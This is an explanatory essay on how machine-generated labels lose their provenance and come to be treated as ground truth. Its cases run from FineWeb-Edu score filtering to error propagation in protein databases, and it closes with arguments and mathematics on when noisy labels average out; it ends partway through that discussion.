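# How unvalidated machine labels come to be treated as ground truth across training generations

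## What a machine label is and how its status is lost

A machine label is a category, score, answer or preference that a model or program assigns to a piece of data. Companies that build AI systems use these labels at almost every stage: to choose the web pages a model trains on, to supply the answers it learns to imitate, to rank its replies and to grade its tests. Many of these labels are right, but few come with a record of how likely they are to be right, so one model's guess can enter the next model's training in the same form as a fact that an expert checked.

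### The basic terms

Machine learning makes a program out of examples. To build a spam filter, an engineer collects thousands of messages, each marked "spam" or "not spam", and runs a training procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs match the marks. Each mark is a label, which Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines as the "answer" or "result" portion of an example. A label can also be a number, such as the price of a house, or a preference between two replies. The procedure adjusts the model to match a label in the same way whether the label is right or wrong.

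Ground truth is the usual name for the labels that a training run or test treats as correct, but the term has two meanings. Google's definition begins with "Reality" and gives the example of whether a student in fact graduated within six years. The international vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), defines it more weakly, as the value of the target variable for an item of labelled data, and notes that this value need not match the real world. According to *Position* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026), the phrase has been used since the 1960s in remote sensing, where it meant measuring something at ground level instead of interpreting an image taken from far above. CEOS's *Ground Truth*, an entry in an Earth observation glossary, notes that such data are another measurement and not necessarily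 a truer one. The ISO/IEC sense fits current practice better, since a training run treats its labels as correct whether or not anyone has checked them.

A gold label has to meet a stricter standard: it must be established by evidence independent of the model being trained or tested, such as an expert's reading, an experiment or a checked proof. A second ISO/IEC definition of ground truth, reproduced in the Estonian glossary AKIT's *ground truth* entry, comes close by adding that the annotations derive from information outside the dataset. Gold labels can still be wrong. Högberg and colleagues point out that radiologists disagree with one another about the same scan, and sometimes with their own earlier reading of it. But a radiologist's mistakes do not come from the model that the hospital wants to test.

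A label's epistemic status is how well supported it is, and by what. The label may be a guess, a prediction with a stated confidence, a reviewed judgement or a verified result. Provenance is the record of who or what produced a piece of data, from which sources and by which steps. A status tag is any mark that stays attached to the data and records its epistemic status or provenance.

Huang and Yang (2026), in *SoK*, audited the labels of 14 public benchmarks for classifying encrypted network traffic and concluded that a published label is a bare string, with none of the information a reader needs to interpret it. In one benchmark the strings are names of server domains, but some papers have treated them as applications and others as websites. Huang and Yang paired each dataset with the tasks that later papers claimed for it, and in 8 of 23 pairs the claimed task was about something other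 than what the labels denote. They also showed that the way labels are assigned can greatly affect their consistency. Using one benchmark's 123,000 recorded sessions, they kept the traffic the same but replaced a rule that copied the label of the whole visit onto every connection with one that used evidence for each connection separately. The two rules could differ most on the 73,373 sessions with servers other than the visited site's own. On those sessions, a normalised measure of how often identical traffic carried conflicting labels fell from 0.42 to 0.017.

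Distillation is the process of training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. An LLM judge is a large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) that grades or compares the outputs of other models.

### One web page on its way into a model

A travel page about the museums and churches of Croatia is a useful example. It is in FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of "educational" web text built by Hugging Face, and its row appears in the preview on the dataset's page, *fineweb edu*.

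First a small model scores the page for educational value on a scale from 0 to 5, and the result is 2.53. The score is second-hand, because the small model learned to imitate scores that a larger language model had given to other pages, but it is still some evidence because it was computed from this page's text. The row doesn't show how far off the score might be.

Rounding then turns 2.53 into 3, and does the same to 3.41, the raw score of a page about Meller's chameleon. Google's glossary describes the general effect in its entry on bucketing, where a model treats every value in the same bucket identically. Rounding discards the difference between a page that barely passes the cutoff and one that passes it easily, and adds no evidence about either.

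A threshold turns the rounded score into a decision, again without adding evidence. Pages that score 3 or more stay, and the filter removes the rest. The threshold is a person's choice rather than a fact about the pages. Because the scores are rounded first, the effective cutoff is near 2.5. Of the first forty rows in the public preview, 25 have raw scores below 3, and applying the same threshold before rounding would have removed them. The decision discards the difference between a 3 and a 5. It also hides the rejected pages, so someone who has only the kept pages cannot count the good ones that the filter rejected. Huang and Yang found the same gap in their own field, where none of the 14 benchmarks let them count what the builders had started from.

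Hugging Face left both the raw and the rounded score in the file, so the record is thin but still intact at this point. Whoever repackages the file next may drop the scores. Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, a small open project for training language models, includes a script that repackages a large sample of the collection, and the user drixo has posted a copy of it as *repackage_data_reference.py*. The script copies each document's "text" field to a new table that has no other columns. According to the comments in the code, this is done for speed, because a training run can stream the smaller files while it works. The resulting dataset, which the account karpathy lists at 97.2 million rows, no longer contains the scores, web addresses or dates. Its name still points to its origin, so a determined user could go back and match the texts. Another repackaging, visible in Hugging Face's change log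 *Upload folder using huggingface_hub*, likewise involved learning nothing new about the pages, but it keeps an "id" column beside the text, which makes the score much easier to recover.

The surviving pages are then given a label. NVIDIA offers a sister classifier that it trained on the same text samples with another model's annotations. The example code on the model card, which GitCode's *nemocurator-fineweb-nemotron-4-edu-classifier* mirrors, assigns "high_quality" to any score of 2.5 or more and "low_quality" to everything else, so pages scoring 2.49 and 2.53 get opposite labels. NVIDIA's *stages.text.classifiers.fineweb_edu* documents separate fields for the label, the raw score and the rounded score, so the scores are lost only if a user chooses to keep the label alone. The label also makes a broader claim than the score did. Hugging Face's scoring prompt focused on grade-school and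 middle-school knowledge, but a reader could easily take "high quality" to cover accuracy, which nobody scored. One of the kept pages, with a raw score of 3.13, explains how to predict a baby's sex from a "Chinese pregnancy calendar".

Finally, a new model trains on the pages. If the file holds only text, each word of a borderline page counts as much as each word of an excellent one. Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *Tracing the Data Trail*, that what the model learns is spread across its weights, which do not link back to the training data. They add that there is a second layer of uncertainty when the training data came from another model whose own sources are unknown.

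That model may then score training text for its successor. Meta used Llama 2 to help build the classifiers that selected text for Llama 3, according to a Meta statement quoted by Hugging Face. Llama 3 supplied the scores used to build FineWeb-Edu, a dataset on which other people now train models. This makes three generations, where a generation is one round of training in which data from earlier models helps to make the next.

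### Label laundering

The only evidence came from the first score, and every later step either preserved the record or removed part of it. "Label laundering" is an informal term with no settled definition; here it means a step that removes the record that a label was a machine's guess without adding evidence that the label is right. Dropping the score column and renaming the pages "high quality" both count. Rounding makes the score less precise but does not count, because the file still shows a score. Dropping the column would not count either if a panel of teachers had first read and approved the kept pages, because their approval is new evidence.

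The definition does not require bad faith. A laundered label may also be correct, but people who use it can no longer tell whether it is.

The laundering metaphor appears mostly in informal writing. A blog post, tianpan.co's *LLM-as-Annotator Quality Control* (2026), describes one model's preferences as "laundered through an annotation interface and treated as ground truth". *Combating Data Laundering in LLM Training* (2026) uses the similar phrase "data laundering" differently, to mean rewriting texts that a developer had no permission to use so that an auditor cannot detect them in the training set. That practice hides where a text came from, whether or not the text is accurate.

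People lost this kind of information long before language models labelled data. Högberg and colleagues describe a standard practice dataset that classes mushrooms as either edible or poisonous. The labels came from a field guide and originally included a third class, "unknown edibility", which somebody merged into "poisonous". The merge is sensible caution for foragers, but researchers who use the dataset to measure accuracy can't tell which "poisonous" mushrooms were originally unknown, because no record survives.

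### A thousand cases

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 scans, of which 100 truly show a disease. A machine labeller goes through them. Its sensitivity, the share of diseased scans it flags, is 90%. Its specificity, the share of healthy scans it clears, is 95%. Multiplying out gives this table:

| | Labelled positive | Labelled negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly positive | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Truly negative | 45 | 855 | 900 |
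| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The labeller is right on 90 + 855 = 945 scans, an accuracy of 94.5%. But 45 of the 135 scans it marked as positive are healthy, so a third of its positives are false. If the dataset's documentation gave only the accuracy, users would have a poor idea of how often a positive label is wrong. The share of false positives among positive labels rises as the disease becomes rarer. With 100 diseased scans among 10,000, the same labeller flags 90 of them and 495 healthy ones. Its accuracy rises slightly, to 94.95%, while about 85% of its positives are false.

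If the hospital later forgets where the labels came from and uses the first thousand as an answer key, a student model that has learned to copy the labeller will agree with the key on every scan and score 100%. A model that is always right will disagree with the key on the 10 missed cases and the 45 false alarms, and score 94.5%, which is the labeller's accuracy. Its apparent sensitivity will be only 67%, because it flags 90 of the 135 scans that the key counts as diseased. Anyone choosing between the two models by score would pick the copy. Patel, a physician who writes a newsletter on medical AI, makes the same complaint about real evaluations, that they measure how well a system agrees with a corrupted key.

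The figure of 100% assumes that the student can reproduce the labeller's mistakes, which depends on the kind of mistake. If the 45 false alarms fell at random, the student would have no pattern to learn and could not match them on new scans. If they all came from, say, old scars that resemble the disease, the student could learn to flag scars. This second kind of error is systematic. It depends on the input, so the same kinds of case go wrong every time and averaging does not remove it. Adding more labellers may not help either. Stanford DAWN's *Using Provenance to Debug Training Data for Software 2.0* describes several address-checking rules that all rely on one knowledge base. They tend to make the same mistakes, and anyone who treats them as independent votes counts those mistakes more than once.

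There are three broad views on how much this matters in practice. One is that unchecked labels, errors included, become accepted as fact as they pass from dataset to dataset. Another is that machine labels are good enough to train on, whatever their origin, if the resulting models perform well; *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025) describes this as a common assumption in earlier work and criticises it. The third is that the labels contain errors, but a checked sample can be used to correct for them. Christensen, Gonçalves and Perron show why the correction is needed in *Bootstrapping with AI/ML-generated labels*, where they warn that even small labelling errors can badly bias a statistical estimate. The disagreement is about seven questions: whether models degrade when they train on generated data (model collapse); whether label errors grow as models train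 on each other's labels; whether passing a filter counts as validation; whether a test can catch errors when a machine wrote its answer key; whether human review makes a machine label independent; whether provenance records survive when people reuse a dataset; and whether status tags in training data affect models at all.

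## The case that unchecked labels come to be treated as fact

The argument that unchecked labels come to be accepted as fact rests on two human habits. People who repeat a claim tend to leave out the words that marked it as uncertain, and people who later find the claim in many places treat the repetition as evidence for it. Both habits occur without computers, and some of the best evidence for them comes from studies of how scientists write.

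### How a claim loses its qualifiers

In the 1970s the sociologists Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar studied a laboratory that worked on brain hormones. Their book *Laboratory Life* sorts statements from scientific papers and conversations into five types. Type 1 is conjecture, which mostly appears at the end of papers or in private talk. Type 2 includes remarks about how good the evidence is. Type 3 attributes the claim to somebody, as when the structure of a hormone "was reported to be X". Type 4 is the textbook form, which drops the attribution and says that the structure is X. Type 5 is so familiar that nobody writes it down, and people say it only when a newcomer asks. On their account, much of a laboratory's work is moving its own claims up this scale and its rivals' claims down.

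They also followed one of the laboratory's papers, about a substance that inhibits growth hormone in rats, through the later literature. It was cited 62 times in 53 papers between 1974 and 1977. Thirty-one simply stated its conclusion as fact in their introductions, four confirmed it with new data, and one raised doubts.

Latour and Woolgar were describing how facts ordinarily come about, and researchers couldn't get on with their work if they kept every qualifier. The problem is that a sentence can move from type 2 to type 4 because somebody did the experiment, or only because people kept repeating it, and the final wording is the same in both cases.

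Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced one medical claim through every English-language paper on it in PubMed, the main index of medical research. The claim was that beta amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, is also produced in the muscles of patients with inclusion body myositis and injures those muscles. Greenberg collected every statement of the claim in 242 papers and the 675 citations attached to those statements, then classed each citation as supportive, neutral or critical. Greenberg also marked which papers contained primary data, meaning results from experiments bearing on the claim. A second investigator checked the extraction for 17% of the papers, including all those with primary data.

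Only ten papers had such data. Four supported the claim, all from the same laboratory, and two of the four probably reported mostly the same results. The other six weakened or refuted it. Three of those six came from independent laboratories and covered 35 patients, of whom 28 had no affected muscle fibres. The other seven patients each had five or fewer, in biopsy sections that typically contain thousands. Yet the four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to primary data. Nobody rebutted the six critical papers, and other researchers mostly didn't cite them.

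Meanwhile the apparent support grew. Greenberg counted citation paths, which are chains of references linking one paper to another. Between 1996 and 2007 the number of supportive citations rose sevenfold, to 636, while supportive paths rose 777-fold, to 220,553. About 63% of all paths ran through one review article that contained no data on the question. Someone who looked up the claim in 2007 would have found it almost everywhere, and would have had to trace the references back a long way to learn how few experiments supported it.

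Along the way, a hypothesis came to be treated as fact without any new experiment. One part of the belief was that amyloid builds up before the other signs of damage. An early paper had stated only that certain deposits "may represent early changes" of the disease, and a later one cited it when stating without qualification that they come first. Of the 37 citations given for this point, nine were to papers that did not cover the order of events. Eight of the nine funding proposals that the US National Institutes of Health released also contained biased citation or invented support.

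Greenberg's study covers only one claim, and he did no experiments on the disease, so it shows that people believed the claim more strongly than the evidence justified, not whether the claim is true. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a similar pattern around an operation to remove bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. A network drawn from 51 follow-up studies was full of mutual citation, while an article that questioned the operation's effectiveness received only two citations. Two cases, neither picked at random, can't show how common the pattern is, but they show that it can go on for years in a field with many experts who are free to check.

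### Why copies add nothing

An example shows how large the mistake can be. Suppose a protein is equally likely to have a certain function or not, and a labeller is right 90% of the time in either case. A "yes" is then nine times as likely if the protein has the function (0.9) as if it doesn't (0.1), so one "yes" moves the odds from 1:1 to 9:1. If three labellers work independently and all answer "yes", the odds become 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 to 1, so their shared answer is wrong about once in 730 times.

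Now suppose the second and third labels are copies of the first. They would match it whether it was right or wrong, so each multiplies the odds by one. The odds stay at 9 to 1, and the shared answer is wrong one time in ten. Someone who sees three matching labels in a file, with no record of where they came from, can't tell whether they were produced independently or copied.

Merely suspecting that later labels are copies can remove most of their value as evidence, even if they were in fact independent. Suppose there is an even chance that each later label is a copy. If the function is there and the first label is "yes", a later label will agree 95% of the time, because half the time it is a copy and in 90% of the other half the labeller gets it right. If the function is absent, the same calculation gives 55%. Each later label that agrees therefore multiplies the odds that the function is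 there by 0.95/0.55, or about 1.7, and three matching labels together multiply them by about 27.

People who run biological databases know this error well. In *Key challenges for the creation and maintenance of specialist protein resources*, Holliday, Bairoch and colleagues (2015) call it "proof by repetition", the assumption that the most common annotations are correct. Their field has also measured the problem for longer than most.

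### Proteins that inherit their labels

Protein databases suit the question because most of their labels are machine labels, many have dates, and laboratory experiments can show which are right. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and sequencing an organism's genes is a cheap way to read their order. Finding out what the protein does, such as which chemical reaction an enzyme speeds up, takes slow experimental work. UniProt, a leading public collection, holds more than 253 million sequences, and according to *Microenvironment awareness pragmatic analysis for generative enzyme function reasoning*, fewer than 0.3% of them have been rigorously reviewed by hand.

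Programs assign most of the functions in the database by copying them from existing entries. A program compares a new protein's sequence with those already in the database, and if it finds a close enough match, it gives the new protein the same function. This is reasonable up to a point, since similar sequences usually descend from a common ancestor and related proteins often have the same function. The new entry then joins the database, where later searches can find it and copy its function.

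Goudey, Geard and colleagues (2022), in *Propagation, detection and correction of errors using the sequence database network*, point out that copying a label from an existing entry assumes that the label is right and that the program has picked a suitable entry. They add that records often omit the source of a copied label. A function that someone established by experiment may therefore look the same as one copied from an earlier copy.

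An error can enter at the first step even when every existing label is right. *More Than 1,001 Problems with Protein Domain Databases* (Wong, Maurer-Stroh and Eisenhaber, 2010) describes a search on the fungal protein Alt a 1 that produced an apparently significant match to a family of bacterial binding proteins. The two shared only a signal peptide, a short stretch that marks a protein for export from the cell. Signal peptides resemble one another for physical reasons, regardless of ancestry. The researchers noticed the error, but such checks are rarely practical across a whole genome. They found segments of this kind in more than a thousand of the 10,340 family models in Pfam, a library that many annotation programs search. These errors are systematic, since programs that use the same models will tend to make them on the same kinds of protein.

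Gilks and colleagues gave the spread of such errors a mathematical form in *Percolation of annotation errors in a database of protein sequences* (2002), and Gilks and Audit later applied the theory to databases arranged in a hierarchy. A toy version, much simpler than theirs, is enough to show why the damage grows:

- Start with 1,000 entries that experimenters have checked.
- Each new entry copies its function from an existing entry picked at random.
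- The program chooses an unsuitable match 5% of the time, and a wrong label never becomes right again by luck.

If C of the N entries so far are correct, the next one is correct with probability 0.95 × C/N. Over many additions, the share of correct entries falls in proportion to (N/1,000)^−0.05. By the time the database reaches a million entries, about 29% of all entries and about a third of the newest are wrong, even though the program's own error rate has stayed at 5%. If the program had copied every new entry directly from one of the 1,000 checked entries, only about 5% would be wrong.

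### What the databases contained

In *Annotation Error in Public Databases*, Schnoes, Brown and colleagues (2009) measured how often real database labels were wrong. They examined 7,255 sequences that four public databases had assigned to 37 enzyme families whose chemistry experimenters had already worked out in detail. Each sequence had to match the pattern of the broad group (the superfamily), match the pattern of the specific family, contain the amino acids that the reaction needs, and score above a cutoff set for that family. A sequence that failed any of these four tests counted as misannotated.

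Swiss-Prot, which human curators maintain, had error rates close to 0% for most families. The other three databases relied largely on automatic labels, and their average error ranged from about 5% to 63% depending on the superfamily. In 10 of the 37 families, more than 80% of the labels in at least one database were wrong.

The rates in those three databases were often nearly identical. In the enolase superfamily, for example, they were 24% in GenBank's NR, 22% in TrEMBL and 22% in KEGG. Schnoes and colleagues weren't surprised, because the databases share many of the same sequences with the same labels. A biologist who looked up a function in NR and then checked it in TrEMBL and KEGG could therefore get three matching answers that provided about as much evidence as one.

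They then sorted the NR sequences by year of deposit. They found essentially no misannotated sequences among the 1993 deposits, but about 40% of the 2005 deposits were misannotated. These are shares of each year's additions within the 37 families, not of the whole database. The share rose while annotation methods were getting more sophisticated. That would be odd if each label were a fresh judgement, but the toy model predicts it when labels come from other labels.

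NR does not record how each sequence got its label, so copying has to be inferred. Schnoes and colleagues describe one sequence labelled "mandelate racemase" that, judging by its structure, is almost certainly a fuconate dehydratase. Eleven other very similar sequences had the same wrong label. When the researchers mapped all the sequences by similarity and date, they found that a single early error was often followed in later years by the same error in similar sequences. Copying is the natural explanation, although a program that made the same mistake independently each time would produce a similar pattern.

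The tests were partly computational, but checks found few errors in them. A literature search contradicted only 6 of 1,155 verdicts of misannotation, and the tests had correctly classed 26 of 27 new sequences that experimenters later characterised. The study has two other limitations. Its families came from superfamilies whose members look alike but catalyse different reactions, which makes them harder than average to label. The researchers also ignored words such as "predicted" and "likely" in the records because nobody had defined them precisely, so some of the labels they counted as wrong did carry a warning.

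Other qualifiers had also disappeared. Some entries were named "mandelate racemase/muconate lactonizing enzyme", which reads like one enzyme with two jobs. No such enzyme exists in that superfamily. The phrase is Pfam's name for a structural segment that many different enzymes share, and someone or some program dropped the word "domain" when copying it. This closely fits the definition of label laundering, but Schnoes and colleagues left it out of their error rates because it fell outside the four tests.

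Laboratory work on a different enzyme class gave an even worse result. Rembeza and Engqvist (2021), in *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation*, tested whether 122 representative sequences of the class had the activity on their labels. They inferred from the results and the sequences' similarity to characterised enzymes that at least 78% of the class was mislabelled. According to *Annotating the microbial dark matter with HiFi-NN*, they estimated that the share later rose to at least 87%.

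A spelling mistake shows the copying more directly. *Annotation inconsistencies beyond sequence similarity-based function prediction* (Promponas, Iliopoulos and Ouzounis, 2015) reports 99 database entries that described a protein as "putaitve", a misspelling of "putative", the word biologists usually use for a function that nobody has confirmed. Sixty-two of the 99 fell into eight families of similar sequences, which suggests that programs had copied the description, including the typo, from protein to protein. However, six of the eight families came from a single genome project, so much of the copying may have happened within one team's files.

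In Promponas and colleagues' other example, a fungal protein entered the databases in May 2010 as a fusion of a nuclear pore protein and an enzyme called aconitase. They found no sign in the expression data that the aconitase part existed, and they attribute the fusion to errors in assembling the genome. Between November 2012 and April 2014, four more entries appeared for related proteins in other fungi. All four are nuclear pore proteins with no resemblance to aconitase, but their descriptions include the word "aconitase".

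Corrections do not spread in the same way. When Schnoes and colleagues rechecked a random sample of 111 wrong labels in NR, 96% were unchanged and only three had been corrected. NR is an archive of what researchers submitted, and its curators can't normally overrule the submitter. Even when a database fixes an entry, the copies stay as they were unless somebody knows where they are. As a remedy, Schnoes and colleagues proposed attaching evidence codes, short tags that record how each function was established.

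An uncorrected label can also mislead people about similar items. *Probabilistic annotation of protein sequences based on functional classifications* describes a protein whose database label was right, but which a statistical method assigned to a different enzyme class with a probability of 1. Anyone who trusted that probability would have replaced the correct label with a wrong one. The error came from a wrong label on a closely related protein, and once the researchers corrected it, the method classified the first protein correctly.

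### When a trained model does the labelling

Biologists increasingly use neural networks for this job, which learn the link between sequence and function from the databases. *Functional annotation of enzyme encoding genes using deep learning* describes DeepECtransformer, a model that predicted functions for 464 unannotated genes of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Its developers tested three of the predictions in the laboratory and reported that all three proteins had the predicted activity.

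de Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions*, went through 453 of the predictions by hand. They judged 136 to be correct but not new. UniProt already listed the same function code for 121 of these, and 87% of the 121 codes were in the version of UniProt from which the developers had built the training data. Agreement with the database was no more a confirmation here than a student's agreement with the textbook.

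*Deep learning gets the glory, deep fact checking gets ignored* (2025), a blog post about the affair, reports that 148 of the remaining predictions repeated the same highly specific functions, up to 12 times each, which is biologically implausible in one bacterium. The problem came to light partly by chance, because de Crécy-Lagard had studied YciO, one of the three proteins that the developers tested, more than a decade earlier. She and her colleagues also caution that showing a protein can take part in a reaction in a test tube does not prove that this is its job in the cell.

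The critique is strong evidence that a model can produce hundreds of specific, official-looking labels with little support. It is weaker evidence for the full argument, because some of the errors look like the model's own rather than inherited ones, and the critique does not trace the labels into anyone else's database or training set. Protein records cannot settle the separate question of what happens to errors when models do train on one another's labels.

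### Too specific, or simply wrong?

A biologist could fairly object that "misannotation" overstates the problem. In NR, 85% of the errors that Schnoes and colleagues found were over-predictions, labels more specific than the evidence allowed. Enzyme functions have a four-part code, the EC number, which runs from a general type of reaction down to an exact one, so a label can be right in the first three parts and wrong in the last. Such an error may matter little to someone who wants a rough overview of the chemistry in a newly sequenced microbe. Holliday and colleagues also acknowledge that copying labels at lenient thresholds helps by giving some label to many proteins that would otherwise have none.

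That objection suggests the harm is smaller, but it doesn't change the mechanism. The evidence in these cases supported "a member of this superfamily", but the record named a particular reaction, dropping the kind of qualifier that Latour and Woolgar watched disappear. An over-specific label can also be substantially wrong. The supposed mandelate racemase is in the correct superfamily, but it probably wouldn't catalyze the reaction it is named for.

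Labels in the protein database Swiss-Prot were close to error-free for most protein families, even though its curators also copy labels between similar proteins. Holliday and colleagues report that over 70% of reviewed entries got their function through similarity to a known protein. Copying can therefore be safe when someone checks the source and the match, and the argument that unchecked labels come to be treated as fact is strongest where nobody does.

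A recent case shows that such errors are mild but persistent. *Knowledge before Reasoning* (2026) tested language models on an enzyme whose label experimenters had corrected to 1.1.1.48, while its relatives in the database kept their old or incorrect numbers. Without search results, the model predicted 1.1.1.100. Given search results, it followed the closest relative and predicted 1.1.1.175. A third setup ran its own searches, found that the relatives disagreed, and predicted 1.1.1.311 with a confidence of only 0.47. All three predictions are right up to the third number and wrong at the fourth, but only the last came with a reason not to copy it.

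## The case that machine labels are good enough to train on

Training treats every label the same way regardless of its source, so a file of machine labels that is 95% right should be at least as useful as a file of human labels that is 93% right. People who hold this view can accept that qualifiers get lost, but they would say that the protein databases went wrong because many of their labels were false, not because programs had written them. They argue that human labels are also full of errors, that training averages many errors out, and that models trained on machine labels perform well.

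### Human labels contain errors too

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. An algorithm flagged labels that clashed with a model's predictions, and five crowd workers reviewed each flagged label that was checked. A label counted as an error if fewer than three workers agreed with it. About half of the flagged labels were errors by this standard. The error rate averaged at least 3.3% across the test sets, ranging from 0.15% in a set of handwritten digits to about 10% in a set of doodles.

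These are minimum figures, because the crowd workers saw only items that the algorithm had flagged. They confirmed errors in about 6% of the 50,000 test images in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Experts then reviewed 1,000 images that the algorithm had not flagged and found label problems in 16% of them, which puts the true rate closer to 20%.

This undermines the assumption that human labels are right, but it doesn't show that machine labels are better. Northcutt and colleagues found fewer errors in datasets with careful human curation than in those that relied more on automatic collection. The errors were mostly systematic, and large models had learned to reproduce them. On the ImageNet photographs whose labels the reviewers corrected, the large model NASNet ranked first of 34 by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones. The rankings over the whole test set hardly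 changed.

*Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) compares machine labels with human judgments more directly. The study tested whether systems that answer questions from retrieved passages take their answers from the passages or from the model's memory. A program changes a fact in the passages, such as a date, and asks the question again. It labels the case "contextual" if the new answer contains the altered date and "parametric" if it contains the original. Three annotators judged 120 cases without seeing these labels. Their majority vote matched the program's label in 82.8% of the 116 comparable cases, while pairs of annotators agreed with each other 74.8% to 81.4% of the time.

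Abbas and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that the program is closer to the consensus than any single annotator is, because they compared the program with a majority vote but the annotators only with each other. If there were only two possible answers, the pairwise figures would mean that an annotator matched the majority about 89% of the time on average, partly because each annotator's own vote counts towards it. A fairer comparison is between the program and individual annotators, who agreed 76.9% to 81.7% of the time. So the program did about as well as a fourth annotator might have done, which still supports the view that a label's origin doesn't matter.

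In 18 of the 20 cases where the majority differed from the program, the program's label was "contextual" and the annotators chose "parametric". In 15 of those, the model had repeated the altered fact while objecting to it. Abbas and colleagues think the annotators saw a plainly false answer and took it for the model's own mistake, which would make this a systematic human error. But in an earlier round, 15 of 18 disagreements came from a flaw in the program, which had altered the passages but not their titles. Fixing it roughly halved the measured rates. The program's labels also come from an experiment on the model rather than from another model's opinion, so the study provides little evidence about labels that language models write.

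Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) tested machine labels directly in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*. Word sense disambiguation is the task of deciding which dictionary sense a word has in a sentence, for example whether "bank" means a riverside or an institution. They had frontier language models relabel SemCor, the standard hand-labelled training corpus, and then retrained three older systems without changing their design. All three improved by several points on test sets they had not relabelled. Since only the training labels changed, this is strong evidence that the machine labels were better. However, the researchers could tell this because they had separate test sets with human labels. On the hardest items even professional lexicographers often disagreed, with an agreement score of 0.537 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so it isn't clear what a correct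 label would be.

### Why random errors average out

Suppose that a fraction p of some kind of scan truly shows a disease, and that a labeller flips each label with probability e, whatever the scan looks like. A scan can end up with a positive label in two ways: it is diseased and the labeller leaves the label alone, or it is healthy and the labeller flips it. Adding the two gives

noisy probability = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = (1 − 2e)p + e

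and subtracting one half from both sides gives

noisy probability − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½).

If e is below one half, 1 − 2e is positive, so the noisy probability is above one half exactly when p is. A model that learns the noisy probabilities accurately and picks the likelier answer will therefore make the same decisions as a model trained on clean labels. This is also how a student can be more accurate than its teacher. If all scans of a certain kind are healthy and the teacher marks a random 20% of them as diseased, the student will learn that "healthy" is the usual label and give that answer every time.

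The noise still means the student needs more labels. With e = 0.2, a true probability of 0.9 appears as 0.74, so the gap to one half shrinks from 0.4 to 0.24. Sampling error falls only with the square root of the number of labels, so the student needs roughly 1/0.6², or 2.8, times as many labels to detect the gap equally reliably. With e = 0.4, it needs 25 times as many.

The result also holds only for a threshold of one half. A hospital might want to follow up every scan with more than a 10% chance of disease. When e is 0.2, even a scan with no chance of disease has a noisy probability of 0.2, so a student that applied the 10% threshold would flag every patient. The correct threshold for the noisy probability is 0.26, but the hospital must know e to calculate it.

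### When errors depend on the input

Real labellers make more mistakes on some inputs than on others. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) proved in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* that this variation leaves the best decisions unchanged if the chance of a label being flipped is below one half everywhere and, for any given input, equal for positives and negatives. The more likely label for each input then remains the more likely one after the errors are added. Under these conditions, blurry scans can have more label errors than sharp ones without changing the best decision for either.

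The crossing point does move if the flip rate exceeds one half for some inputs. Suppose all 45 false alarms in the earlier example of 1,000 scans fell among 50 healthy scans with old scars. The flip rate on those scans is then 90%, so their noisy probability of disease is 0.9 although the true probability is 0, and the student learns to flag scars.

It also moves if the labeller errs more often in one direction, even when it is usually right. Let a be the share of diseased scans that it misses and b the share of healthy scans that it wrongly flags. The noisy probability is then (1 − a)p + b(1 − p), which crosses one half at

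p = (½ − b) / (1 − a − b).

Suppose 30% of scarred scans show the disease, and the labeller flags all of these but also 40% of the healthy ones. It is right on 72% of the scarred scans, but it labels 58% of them positive. A student that can't tell the scarred scans apart therefore calls them all diseased and is right on only 30%, far fewer than the labeller. These errors lower the crossing point, the share of diseased scans above which the student calls every scarred scan diseased, from one half to one sixth.

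In an experiment by Khan and Misri (2026), random label errors did less harm than errors between easily confused answers. For *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, they trained a small model to sort messages, for example by department, using 2,818 examples that a language model had written and labelled. The model reached 86.9% accuracy. Replacing 10% of the labels with random wrong ones made no detectable difference, and replacing 20% lowered accuracy by 3.4 points. Replacing 20% with the wrong answer that models most easily confuse with the right one lowered it by 7.4 points. Each figure comes from a single run, and Khan and Misri used the test items to choose the confusable answers, which may exaggerate the gap.

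The more damaging kind of error may also be common in practice. A second language model disagreed with the original labels on 3.5% of the test items. In 16 of its 33 disagreements on multiple-choice questions, it picked the confusable answer.

Language models trained from scratch show a milder version of the effect. For *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) built a corpus in which every mathematics problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only reproduced what it had read would give each solution equal probability. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters put 59.0% of the probability on the correct solution, though smaller models showed no preference. When every error followed the same false rule, the figure was 48.8%, so the model did not favour the correct solution. The models slightly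 disfavoured one false rule of another type, which Krestnikov could not explain.

The same arithmetic appears in reinforcement learning, where a model tries many answers and a program called a verifier rewards those it accepts. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) showed that the direction of learning depends on J, which is 1 minus the rate at which the verifier accepts wrong answers, minus the rate at which it rejects right ones. If both rates equal e, J is 1 − 2e, the factor in the formula above. In their theory, errors merely slow learning if J is positive, the model drifts if J is zero, and it gets steadily worse if J is negative.

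Some models tolerate a surprising amount of random error. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes one model that reached 72.02% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.85% without the flips. Another model collapsed when only 30% were flipped, although J was still positive, so the theory leaves something out.

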